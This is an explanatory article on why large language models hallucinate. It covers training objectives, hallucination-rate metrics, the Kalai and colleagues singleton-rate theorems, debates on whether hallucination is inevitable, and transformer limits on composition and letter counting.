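# Model size, architecture and training errors as causes of hallucination in large language models

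## What a hallucination is and how a large language model is built and trained

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It answers a question one piece of text at a time, picking each piece according to how probable it is given all the text before it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on these models, and all of them sometimes produce fluent but false statements, which researchers call hallucinations.

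*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of DeepSeek-V3, an openly released model with about 600 billion adjustable numbers. On 11 May 2025, the researchers asked it for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to reply with a day and month only if it knew. Over three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Kalai's birthday is in autumn. Other models make the same kind of error. When the researchers asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, the models gave three different titles with three different years, all wrong.

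A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model states as fact. This definition excludes gibberish and misspellings, which are not plausible, and fiction and openly hedged guesses, which are not stated as fact. Some writers use a broader definition. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, include fluent text that outside evidence does not support, so a true detail can count as a hallucination if the source document lacks it. Many authors also distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the prompt, from extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or the world. The birthday error is extrinsic. Kalai and colleagues give an intrinsic example, in which they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK" and it answered "2" or "3" in ten trials, although the correct answer is one. The prompt contained everything needed to count the letter,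 whereas the training data may never have contained the birthday, so the two errors probably have different causes.

### The parts of a model

A large language model works on numbers, so software first cuts the text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies and adds the numbers it receives and passes the results to the next layer. The multipliers are the model's parameters, and a model's size normally means the number of parameters it has.

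Nearly all large language models use a layered design called the transformer, whose distinctive part is attention. At each position in the text, attention assigns a weight to every earlier position and mixes in information from those positions in proportion to the weights. In "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, and she", attention lets information about "Marie Curie" reach the position of "she". The transformer has no built-in way to represent word order, so designers add a signal that marks each token's position.

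After the last layer, the model converts its final numbers into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program uses these probabilities to pick one token, appends it to the text and runs the computation again. Because the pick usually involves chance, a model asked three times for the same person's birthday can give three different dates.

### How training sets the parameters

The parameters start out as random numbers. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, a training program shows the model a great body of text and adjusts the parameters so that the model gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. The score that the program tries to lower is the cross-entropy loss. For a text of n tokens it is

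loss = −(1/n) × Σ log p(token i | all tokens before i)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really followed. If the model gave that token a probability of one half, the token adds 0.69 to the sum; at one in a hundred it adds 4.6. Minimising this loss amounts to what statisticians call maximum-likelihood estimation, that is, choosing the parameters that make the training text as probable as possible.

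The training formula has no term for truth. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's summary of the research by Kalai et al., points out that pretraining text carries no labels marking statements as true or false. The model receives only examples of fluent language and has to approximate their overall distribution.

If the training text contains many sentences of the form "so-and-so was born on" followed by a date, but none about Kalai, a model completing such a sentence about him can expect the lowest loss by spreading its probability over the calendar, roughly 1/365 to each day. Putting most of the probability on "I don't know" would raise its expected loss, since people who write "was born on" hardly ever continue that way. Sampling from the spread-out distribution produces a specific date that is wrong 364 times in 365, even though the procedure has worked correctly.

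Scaling laws are curves fitted to the results of many training runs. They show that the loss on fresh text falls smoothly as parameters, data and computation grow, though each further improvement requires a larger increase than the last. Developers kept building bigger models largely because of this regularity, which also gives some reason to doubt that large models are too unwieldy to train. But the loss is a limited guide to hallucination, because it is an average over all tokens and most tokens are not rare facts. OpenAI notes that errors in spelling and bracket-matching disappear with scale because both follow consistent patterns, while arbitrary facts that rarely appear cannot be predicted from patterns. Extra parameters may let a model store more of the facts in its data, but they cannot recover a date that the data leave out.

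Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a smaller set of chosen examples. Many then use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People judge the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the training program adjusts the first model to earn higher predicted scores. Developers often want this stage to reduce hallucination, and they can use it to train abstention, which means giving an answer such as "I don't know" instead of guessing. DeepSeek-V3 had been through post-training when it produced its three dates, so the account of the base model above cannot fully explain them.

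### The claim that size, structure and bad training are to blame

A common explanation of hallucination is that these models are so large and complex that training them goes wrong, and recent surveys contain versions of it. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, list three training-related causes: overfitting (learning particular training examples instead of general patterns), insufficient or misaligned fine-tuning, and "architectural biases". Alansari and Luqman, in a section on architecture, name attention that spreads too thinly over long inputs, position signals that weaken with length, left-to-right processing and the training objective. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, trace one class of hallucinations to the model's "fundamental architecture and optimization process". *Survey and analysis of hallucinations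 in large language models* groups architecture, pretraining data and behaviour at the time of answering under the heading "model-internal".

The evidence behind these statements is thin. For architectural biases, Lamba and colleagues cite only the paper that introduced GPT-3 and one that, going by its title, describes a text-to-speech system. They present the second as a study of text generation and extend its lesson to language models in general. Their survey rests on 30 of 157 candidate publications, and they dropped 58 of the others because they could not get the full text. Alansari and Luqman support each architectural cause with citations and a plausible mechanism, but their section on architecture doesn't quantify how much hallucination any of the causes produces. Pesaranghader and Li focus mainly on detecting and correcting errors in financial documents, and they too rely on citations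 to argue for the causes. The claim may still be true, but these surveys are a poor place to look for a test of it.

The claim conflates several ideas, including size and structural complexity. Size is the number of parameters, while structural complexity concerns what kinds of parts a model has and how they connect. An engineer can make a transformer ten times larger by widening its layers and stacking more of them, without adding a new kind of part, and can also build a tiny model with an elaborate design. If attention itself caused hallucination, small transformers would hallucinate too. If size caused it, changing the parameter count within one fixed design should change the rate. Testing these two predictions requires separate experiments.

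"Training error" is an even looser term. Textbooks use it for the error rate on the training examples, but people who blame hallucination on training usually mean something else. The term can mean at least three things.

Training error can mean whatever correct training cannot learn from a finite body of text, such as a birthday the text never mentions. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) call this estimation error. They distinguish it from approximation error, which arises when the model's form cannot represent the pattern, however much data it gets. They classify letter-counting mistakes as approximation error, which supports blaming architecture for at least some mistakes. For arbitrary facts, however, Kalai and Vempala argue in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* for a statistical cause "having nothing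 to do with the transformer LM architecture or data quality". Their argument relies on calibration, the agreement between a model's probabilities and how often its claims are true. The size of the effect depends on the singleton rate, the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data.

It can also mean that the training program works as designed but the objective rewards the wrong thing. Next-token prediction rewards resemblance to text. Tests that give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention reward guessing, because a randomly guessed birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" never earns it. The objective is not part of the network, although Alansari and Luqman place it under architecture. The same transformer can train on a different objective, and other kinds of network can train on next-token prediction.

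A training error can also mean a fault in the run, such as a sudden jump in the loss, too much precision lost to rounding, or a defective chip that returns wrong sums. The surveys by Lamba and colleagues, Alansari and Luqman, and Pesaranghader and Li do not include loss spikes, rounding problems or hardware errors in their lists of training causes, although these are probably what most people picture when they hear that training "went wrong". In these surveys, flawed training mostly means problems with objectives, fine-tuning data and overfitting.

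These causes need different remedies. Repeating the same training on working equipment would fix a fault in the run but not a bad objective. Changing the objective could teach a model to abstain when asked for Kalai's birthday, but the model would still need more data or a search tool to give the correct date.

### Two ways to count hallucinations

Comparing models requires a number, and researchers report two different ones, often under the same name. The overall error rate is the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly. The conditional hallucination rate takes only the questions that the model did not get right, abstentions included, and gives the share of those that it answered wrongly:

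conditional hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + abstained)

Suppose two hypothetical models are each asked the same 100 questions. Model A answers 60 correctly and 36 incorrectly, and abstains on 4. Model B answers 30 correctly and 42 incorrectly, and abstains on 28. A has the lower overall error rate, 36% against 42%. But of the 40 questions A failed to answer correctly, it gave a false answer to 36, a conditional rate of 90%. B gave a false answer to 42 of its 70, or 60%. A user would therefore see fewer false answers from A, but A is much less likely to abstain when it lacks the correct answer.

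Results from real models show how much abstention alone can change both numbers. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI reports almost equal accuracy for its models o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini, but a very large difference in error rates. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark built on a knowledge graph (a database of entities and the relations between them), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described 38.8% of entities correctly, but Gemma hallucinated about twice as often. The table lists these figures beside the invented ones. The conditional rates for the real models and the abstention shares for Llama and Gemma are calculated from the published numbers.

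| Model | Right | Wrong (overall error rate) | Abstained | Conditional hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (invented) | 60% | 36% | 4% | 90% |
| B (invented) | 30% | 42% | 28% | 60% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 99% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 33% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38.8% | 58.7% | 2.5% | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.8% | 30.0% | 31.2% | 49% |

The "8B" and "9B" stand for billions of parameters, so Llama and Gemma are close in size as well as in measured knowledge. Size is therefore unlikely to explain such a wide gap between them. But the two models come from different companies and differ in data and post-training, so the comparison cannot identify the cause.

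Published hallucination rates use different definitions. OpenAI uses "rate of hallucination" for the overall error rate. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that benchmarks models, and the paper behind its test, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), use "hallucination rate" for the conditional rate, the share of non-correct responses in which the model answered instead of abstaining. *Jais 3* (2026), a paper on an Arabic-centred model family, reports a "non-hallucination rate", the share of non-correct responses in which the model abstained. A non-hallucination rate of 90% is therefore equivalent to a hallucination rate of 10% as Artificial Analysis defines it.

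Neither rate is enough to judge a model by itself. A model that answers every question with "I don't know" scores zero on both, but it is useless. The conditional rate is also hard to compare between models because it is calculated over a different set of questions for each one. The 40 questions that A failed to answer correctly are probably harder, on average, than the 70 that B failed to answer correctly. If a larger model stores more facts, its overall error rate can fall while its conditional rate stays the same or even rises. If the conditional rate rises, two researchers comparing the same pair of models could correctly report opposite effects of size on hallucination, depending on which rate they used.

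## Proofs that hold for any model, whatever its architecture

In their 2026 *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues prove that even a well-designed model that learned perfectly from flawless data would state falsehoods about some kinds of fact, as long as its probabilities match the frequencies in that data. Poor architecture and faulty training therefore cannot be the only causes of hallucination. They treat a language model as an assignment of probabilities to texts, regardless of how the model computes them, so the theorem applies equally to a transformer, an older kind of network and a lookup table.

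### The Is-It-Valid task

The proof compares writing text with judging whether text is valid. It starts from a finite set of plausible texts, split into valid texts, V, and errors, E. An admission such as "I don't know Zdan's birthday" counts as valid. The training text follows a distribution p, under which errors have zero probability. The model has its own distribution, p̂, and err is the probability that a text drawn from p̂ is an error.

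Kalai and colleagues then define a task that they call Is-It-Valid, in which a classifier receives one text and labels it valid or invalid. Half of the test texts come from p, so they are valid. The other half are errors picked at random, with every error equally likely. Any language model can act as the classifier. It accepts a text if p̂ gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and otherwise rejects it. The share of test texts that it labels wrongly is err_iiv. The theorem is

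err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors, so it is small when errors far outnumber valid texts. The last term, δ, is |p̂(T) − p(T)|, where T is the set of texts that the classifier accepts, p̂(T) is the probability that the model gives to T, and p(T) is the share of real text that falls in T.

The proof deals separately with the errors that the classifier accepts and the valid texts that it rejects.

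Suppose the classifier accepts k errors. Each appears in the test with probability 1/(2|E|), so together they add k/(2|E|) to err_iiv. The model gave each one a probability above 1/|E|, so it generates them with total probability at least k/|E|, which is twice their contribution to err_iiv.

Let B be the set of rejected texts. Half of the test texts come from p, which generates only valid texts, so wrongly rejected texts add p(B)/2 to err_iiv. Every text is in either T or B, so p̂ and p also differ by δ on B, and p(B) is at most p̂(B) + δ. p̂(B) is the model's probability of generating an error in B plus its probability of generating a valid text in B. The second probability is at most |V|/|E|, because B contains at most |V| valid texts and the model gives each a probability of at most 1/|E|. Therefore p(B), which is twice the contribution of the wrongly rejected texts, is at most the model's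 probability of generating an error in B, plus |V|/|E|, plus δ.

Adding the two parts gives 2 × err_iiv ≤ err + |V|/|E| + δ, which rearranges into the theorem.

A model that rarely generated errors, with δ and |V|/|E| both small, would therefore be a good detector of errors. If the training data give no way to tell true claims from false ones, no such detector can exist, and the model must generate errors. Kalai and colleagues prove the same result for models that answer questions, where err is the overall error rate and |V|/|E| becomes the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong ones.

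### Why successful training keeps δ small

A model can avoid errors if δ is large. A model that always outputs "I don't know" never errs, but its δ is close to 1 because it puts all its probability on a text that makes up only a small part of real writing. A small δ does not show that a model is good. A model that spreads its probability evenly over every plausible text has a δ of zero, and nearly everything it generates is false.

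δ is a weak measure of calibration. Kalai and Vempala use a stricter version in their 2024 proof. They call a model calibrated if, for any probability z, the claims that it generates with probability about z appear in real text with an average frequency of about z. δ checks the agreement at only one threshold.

Pretraining pushes δ towards zero because of the cross-entropy loss. Suppose that a model gives 70% of its probability to the texts in T, while only 60% of real text falls there. Multiply the model's probabilities for those texts by a factor s and rescale everything so that the total is 1 again. The loss changes by

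−p(T) × log s + log(s × p̂(T) + 1 − p̂(T))

At s = 1, the slope of this expression is p̂(T) − p(T), here 0.1, and its absolute value is δ. A positive slope means that a slightly smaller s would lower the loss, so training has not reached a minimum. At a minimum, the slope is zero and therefore δ is too. The argument requires only that the model be flexible enough to make this one simple adjustment.

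Under this theorem, hallucination can result from successful pretraining, so it doesn't show that training went wrong. Better pretraining makes δ smaller, which increases the amount of hallucination the theorem guarantees. Poor training might leave δ so large that the theorem no longer guarantees any hallucination, but this would do little to make the model more truthful.

The loss in this argument is an average over all text from the source, including text the model has never seen. A model that only repeated its training documents word for word would make no errors if those documents contained none, but it would give no probability to anything new. Kalai and colleagues point out in their 2025 preprint that such a model fails at the basic task of estimating the distribution of language.

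Indirect evidence suggests that real base models are calibrated. The preprint reproduces OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. The measurements used multiple-choice questions with four options, and Kalai and Vempala, who use the same graphs, note that this kind of calibration differs from the kind in their theorem.

### Facts that appear only once

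To get a number from the theorem, Kalai and colleagues consider facts that follow no pattern. In their model, each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from a list of possible answers, independently of the other questions. Each training example contains either that answer or an abstention. Birthdays roughly fit this model, since each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones.

Their bound depends on the singleton rate, which is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data divided by the number of training examples. This rate estimates how often a new example would concern a fact missing from the data, using an idea of Alan Turing's that I. J. Good published in 1953. If one training example is removed and treated as new, its fact is missing from the remaining data only if it was a singleton. So if 20% of examples are singletons, roughly 20% of new examples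 should contain facts missing from the training data.

The singleton rate is a share of training examples, which can differ greatly from the share of distinct facts. Suppose that 100 examples give ten celebrities' birthdays eight times each and twenty private people's birthdays once each. The singleton rate is 20%, although two-thirds of the people appear only once. The guaranteed error rate applies when each person comes up in questions as often as in the training data, so someone who asked only about private people would see more errors.

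With N training examples, the bound holds with a probability of at least 99% for any training algorithm:

err ≥ singleton rate − 2/(smallest number of wrong answers) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The proof, in the supplement by Kalai and colleagues, relies on the fact that training cannot depend on a date missing from the data, so the true date can be treated as if it were picked at random after training. Whatever dates the model accepts for that person, its expected error rate on the Is-It-Valid task is then exactly one half. Averaged over all the missing facts, err_iiv is therefore at least about half of their share. The factor of 2 in the theorem cancels the half, which leaves a lower bound close to the singleton rate. The term with N allows for chance variation in the sample.

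The supplement also describes a training procedure that nearly reaches this floor. It memorises every answer in the data. For questions the data don't answer, it abstains at the rate found in the training text and otherwise picks an answer at random. The resulting model is perfectly calibrated. With probability at least 99%, its error rate is at most the singleton rate plus 13/√N.

The table applies both results to birthdays, assuming a singleton rate of 20% and a δ of zero. The percentages come from the published formulas, including a small correction to the memoriser's ceiling.

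| Training examples | Guaranteed minimum error rate for any model | Maximum error rate for the memoriser |
|---|---|---|
| 100 thousand | none | 24.1% |
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 19.3% | 20.0% |

With fewer than about 330,000 examples, the bound guarantees nothing because the allowance for chance exceeds the singleton rate. With ten billion, the bound is less than one percentage point below the rate a simple memoriser achieves. Kalai and colleagues chose the 20% singleton rate as an illustration and do not report the rate for birthdays in any real training corpus.

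Kalai and Vempala's 2024 bound has the same form but does not cover questions or abstentions, and is much weaker for birthdays. At 99% confidence, it subtracts 300 times the ratio of facts to possible falsehoods. For birthdays that is 300/364, or 82 percentage points, which eliminates the guarantee. The bound suits facts with far more wrong versions, such as who ate what for lunch, where, when and why. It also assumes that, given the training data, all unseen claims have the same expected frequency. Without that assumption, the subtracted term grows with the number of training documents, and *Innovation* (2026) notes that the bound guarantees nothing once the corpus is large enough relative to the number of unseen claims.

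### What extra parameters can change

The singleton bound contains no term for the number of parameters, and its proof holds however much memory or computing power a model has. Making a calibrated model larger therefore cannot reduce its error rate below the bound.

More parameters could still bring a model closer to the floor, because the memoriser needs room to store every answer in its training data and a small network may not have enough. For facts that appear many times, the floor is close to zero, so any errors need another explanation. Kalai and Vempala cite references to books and articles as an example. Most publications appear repeatedly, on authors' web pages and in several indexes, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one possible cause, since the parameters must store much more than titles, and they expect that different architectures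 and training methods could reduce such errors. Kalai and colleagues suggest that approximation error could be the cause.

The proofs weaken an architectural explanation offered by some writers, that models hallucinate because they produce text one token at a time, which can commit them to a sentence with no truthful ending. Kalai and Vempala reply that any probability distribution over whole documents can be rewritten as a series of next-token probabilities, and that the training loss for a document is the sum of the losses for its tokens. Predicting tokens and modelling documents are therefore statistically the same task. Kalai and Vempala accept that generating one token at a time may still cause trouble for transformers, because they can do only a limited amount of computation.

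More training data can lower the floor on hallucination if the new documents repeat facts that used to appear only once. But new documents also add facts that appear nowhere else, such as details in the minutes of a town meeting. Kalai and Vempala observe that where frequencies follow a power law, with a few very common items and many rare ones, a constant fraction of items often appears exactly once however large the dataset grows. Developers also remove duplicate documents from their training data, which may leave some repeated facts appearing only once.

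### How far the result reaches

The guarantee applies to calibrated models, which in practice means base models. Post-training can worsen a model's calibration while reducing its hallucinations, and Kalai and colleagues argue that a well-aligned model should be poorly calibrated in this sense. The theorem therefore does not explain why hallucinations persist after post-training. The same researchers attribute that largely to tests that reward guessing.

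Real facts are also less arbitrary than the ones in the proof. A surname may hint at a birthplace, and someone who eats the same lunch every day is easy to predict. A model that learns such patterns can do better than chance on facts it has never seen, so the singleton rate may overstate the minimum hallucination rate for those facts. These patterns are much more common in job titles and home towns than in birthdays.

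The proof's other simplifications probably make the floor too low. It assumes that the training data contain no errors, that the questions people ask resemble those in the training data, and that each fact can be written in only one way. Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates when these assumptions fail. Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training data does not remove the floor, since the proof already covers such examples. A calibrated model learns to produce "I don't know" about as often as it appears in the training text, and that frequency may have little to do with what the model has learned.

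### A test of the singleton prediction

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. The researchers began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. Each fact was a record from the film database IMDb listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They trained each model on 10,000 records and had it generate 10,000 new ones. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records rose almost in a straight line, from about 0% to about 50%.

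The slope is half what the bound would require of a perfectly calibrated model. This is consistent with the theorem, which subtracts miscalibration, because miscalibration rose along with the singleton rate. But the singleton rate alone would have predicted the number of errors poorly. Miao and Kearns chose not to estimate exact coefficients because these varied widely with the type of model, its capacity and the data.

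They then fine-tuned four transformers, two from the T5 family and two from the GPT-2 family, on invented biographies with singleton rates between 15.5% and 99.8%. Lower singleton rates again led to less hallucination. The bigram model showed the same pattern without attention or layers, which supports the claim that the effect does not depend on transformer architecture. However, all four transformers are tiny by current standards and had already been pretrained on other text.

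Miao and Kearns also tested the calibration term by making their models overconfident. At a singleton rate of 27.65%, they repeated 5% of the training examples ten times towards the end of training. This reduced hallucination in the smaller T5 model by about 40% and left its error rate on direct questions roughly unchanged. In the GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination, and only early repetition reduced it, by 8–10%. The effect of the intervention therefore depended on architecture. The theorem allows for this, because poorer calibration lowers the minimum hallucination rate it predicts but does not necessarily lower the actual rate.

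This check was not fully independent. The published paper acknowledges discussions with Kalai and Vempala and lists its reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, which match the two men's initials and affiliations.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) make the stronger claim that no language model can ever be free of hallucination. They imagine a world in which a function f gives the single correct answer to every question, and they define a model as hallucinating if it gets at least one question wrong however long it trains.

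Their proof uses diagonalisation, a method that Georg Cantor devised to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. All the models under consideration, at every stage of their training, can be listed as h0, h1, h2 and so on, and all possible questions as s0, s1, s2 and so on. The function f can then be defined so that the correct answer to s0 differs from h0's answer, the correct answer to s1 differs from h1's, and so on. Every model then gets at least one question wrong. If the correct answer to each question also differs from the answers of all the models earlier in the list, every model gets infinitely many questions wrong.

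The list can include every model whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. Xu and colleagues say that this covers all existing language models. Adding layers to one of them produces another model already on the list, so the proof still applies to larger models. Xu and colleagues also give practical examples, such as asking for every string of length n that can be made from two given letters. There are 2^n of these, so for large n the model cannot write them all out in the time it has.

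This proof is a weak explanation of everyday hallucination. It defines truth as a function built to contradict the models on the list, and nothing connects that function with facts such as birthdays or legal cases. It also treats one wrong answer the same as a million. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not explain hallucinations on problems that models can compute, and most factual questions are of this kind.

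Kalai and colleagues reply in their preprint that only base models have to hallucinate. They describe a simple program that never does. It uses a database of answers and a calculator to answer questions such as the chemical symbol for gold or the sum of 3 and 8, and it answers "I don't know" to everything else. Kalai and Vempala likewise warn against taking their own theorem as proof that hallucination is inevitable.

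Xu and colleagues partly anticipate this reply. They accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and they restrict their claim to models that eventually answer some question from outside their training data. They also say their main theorem does not apply to models that consult an outside source of knowledge. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether the model or the world is chosen first, and both claims can be true. Xu and colleagues show that any given model goes wrong in some possible world, while Kalai and colleagues need only one program that never goes wrong in the actual world. The calculator would fail in a world where 3 plus 8 is not 11, but it doesn't need to work there.

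The database program is reliable, but it refuses nearly every question. The preprint cites Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) and Kalavasis and colleagues (2025) on a related trade-off between validity (avoiding invalid output) and breadth (being able to produce the full range of valid output). According to the preprint, they prove that for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or miss part of the valid range. This is a more useful sense in which hallucination may be unavoidable, because it depends on how much a model is supposed to be able to say.

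Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal argument but deny that it matters in practice. A model can hallucinate on infinitely many inputs and still do so extremely rarely. For example, if somebody picks the number 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8 and so on, the chance of picking a number greater than 20 is less than one in a million, even though there are infinitely many such numbers. Suzuki and colleagues prove that, with enough correct training examples, a suitable algorithm can make the probability of hallucination arbitrarily small. They conclude that where hallucination is a practical problem, the cause is the data or the algorithm rather than the limit that the diagonal argument proves.

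Suzuki and colleagues' algorithm is another memoriser, which stores every question and answer in its training data and returns an empty string for any question it has not seen. Almost every short question eventually appears in the data, and very long questions are rare. But the amount of data the proof requires grows exponentially with question length. For questions of up to 50 characters, written with 26 letters and a space, the formula gives more than 10⁷³ examples. They count an empty reply as a hallucination unless it happens to be an acceptable answer. If an empty reply counts as an abstention instead, the memoriser never hallucinates, however little data it has.

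Suzuki and colleagues set aside Kalai and Vempala's theorem because they take it to concern training data that differ from the real world. That is a misreading, since Kalai and Vempala draw their training documents from the same distribution they use to judge the model. The two results are nevertheless compatible, because the singleton rate and the theorem's lower bound on hallucination are both close to zero when there is so much data that nearly every question has appeared many times. Real corpora are nowhere near that size. Suzuki and colleagues show that any method that assumes nothing about language needs almost that much data, so a practical model has to rely on the regularities of language to manage with less.

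## What the transformer's structure can and cannot represent

A model can learn a regularity only if its architecture can represent it. If it cannot, more training data will not remove the resulting errors, and the architecture is a cause of them. Kalai and colleagues quantify this limit with their Is-It-Valid task. Let G be the set of all classifiers that one kind of language model could supply, with any parameters and any threshold for accepting a text, and let opt(G) be the lowest error rate that any classifier in G achieves on the task. No model of that kind can have an error rate on the task, err_iiv, below opt(G) at any threshold, so opt(G) can replace err_iiv in the general theorem.

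For multiple-choice questions with one right answer and no option to abstain, they prove a bound that does not depend on calibration:

err ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × opt(G)

C is the number of choices. The proof uses an acceptance threshold drawn at random between 0 and 1, so the classifier accepts each answer with the probability the model gives it. Half of the test items are right answers, and rejecting them adds err/2 to the expected error. The other half are wrong answers drawn evenly from C − 1 possibilities, and accepting them adds err/(2(C − 1)). At least one threshold does no worse than this average, so opt(G) is at most the sum of the two terms. Rearranging this inequality gives the bound.

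The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues applies the bound to trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two and dominated the field in the 1980s and 1990s. The two prompts are "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", and the possible endings are "her mind" and "his mind". A trigram model predicts the next word from "out of" alone, so it must give "her mind" the same probability, q, after both prompts. It errs with probability 1 − q on the first prompt and q on the second, which averages to one half whatever q is. The bound also gives one half, since C is 2 and opt(G) is 1/2. A transformer avoids the error because its attention mechanism can use the earlier "She" or "He".

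The bound describes the best model that a design allows. Kalai and colleagues separately list the case where the design is expressive enough but the trained model fits badly. Unsuccessful training would belong to that case, and opt(G) does not measure how often it happens.

### Letters hidden inside tokens

DeepSeek-V3's miscount of the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" is a present-day example of an error caused by a poor model. The network receives the word as tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K rather than letter by letter. To count the Ds in one pass, it would need to have learned each token's spelling and add up the Ds internally.

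DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. It counts letters reliably by spelling out the word, which gives each letter its own place in the text, and then checking the letters in turn. Kalai and colleagues conclude that R1 is the better model for the task. But DeepSeek built R1 on the same base model as V3, so the two share an architecture. R1 could spell the word only because its parameters contained the spelling of the tokens.

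A transformer can therefore represent the answer if it is allowed to write out its steps. Tokenisation makes a one-pass answer difficult, and V3 answered in one pass. Kalai and colleagues also consider whether such questions differ too much from the training text, but they think this matters less because R1 succeeded. Neither explanation applies to birthdays, because spelling out a name does not reveal when its owner was born.

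### Combining two facts in one layer

A language model can give the wrong birthday for Frédéric Chopin's father even when the prompt states that his father was Nicolas Chopin and that Nicolas was born on 15 April 1771. The question requires function composition, which means applying one function (father of) and then another (birthday of) to the result. In *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) present weakness at function composition as a possible root cause of hallucination.

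They consider a prompt that lists the mothers of n people and the professions of n people, then asks for the profession of John's mother. A single attention layer must produce the answer at the position of "John". They prove that it cannot do so reliably if

H × (d + 1) × p < n log₂ n

Here H is the number of attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention calculation within the layer. Each head outputs d numbers, stored with p bits each. (The theorem calls d the embedding dimension, but the proof counts the output of each head.)

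The proof treats the layer as a communication channel with limited capacity. Attention computes a weighted average, so the sentences about professions can influence the result only through two sums per head: the weighted sum of their contents, which is d numbers, and the sum of their weights, which is one number. Across H heads, at p bits per number, these sums hold H(d + 1)p bits. The attention weights at the position of "John" cannot single out Helen's profession, because they are computed before the information that Helen is John's mother reaches that position. The sums would therefore have to encode the whole list of professions, which takes n log₂ n bits. If they hold fewer, two different lists must produce the same sums, and the layer will answer some question about one of them wrongly.

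Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads per layer, each of which outputs 128 numbers, and it usually runs at 16 bits. The left side is then 32 × 129 × 16, or 66,048 bits, and the condition holds once n passes about 5,300, which would take a prompt of more than 10,000 sentences. With 10,000 people, Peng and colleagues' formula guarantees an error rate of at least about 17% on randomly chosen facts. This guaranteed minimum never exceeds one third.

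Llama also has 32 layers, and the bound covers only one. With two layers, the first can bring "Helen" to John's position and the second can look up Helen's profession. Peng and colleagues note that their argument applies even to a plain look-up such as "where was Einstein born?" if a single layer must answer at the last token. In that case, the last token has not yet received the information that the question is about Einstein.

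Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, extend the result to deeper models. They define a chain of L functions, each of which needs the previous result, and prove that a transformer with L layers fails on it when

H × d × p ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

where n is now the length of the prompt. For Llama's dimensions the left side is 65,536. Even a one-layer model of that width would be certain to fail only on prompts of about 10⁷⁷ tokens, and for two layers the figure is about 10¹²³³. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) likewise finds that the bound applies at no physically possible prompt length, and uses it only to explain why written steps help with sequential tasks.

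A small model can solve Chen and colleagues' task with one extra layer, or with a single layer if it writes out L reasoning steps. The task is hard partly because tokens in today's chatbots cannot attend to later tokens. A transformer without that restriction needs only about log L layers. Other designs can have the same weakness. *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) adapts Peng and colleagues' proof to one-layer state-space models, a family of recurrent networks. These networks read text in order and carry forward a summary of fixed size.

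These results imply that depth matters more than size. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that widening a transformer with a fixed number of layers, even by a power of the input length, leaves it within TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve. The transformer also stays within TC⁰ if it can write out intermediate steps but their number grows only with the logarithm of the input length. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) reports a similar need for depth in experiments, where models required a great deal of training data, and more layers as the number of linked facts in a question grew.

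Peng and colleagues also show that, for any fixed number of layers, a program can compute a transformer's output on a prompt of N tokens with working memory proportional to log N, because it can recompute intermediate values instead of storing them. Most computer scientists believe that this is too little memory for problems such as deciding, from a list of direct flights, whether one city can be reached from another. If they are right, transformers that answer without written steps must fail on some large instances. But the conjecture is unproven, and the theory gives no estimate of how large those instances are. According to earlier work that Chen and colleagues cite, a transformer that writes out enough steps can carry out any algorithm whose running time is a fixed power of the input length.

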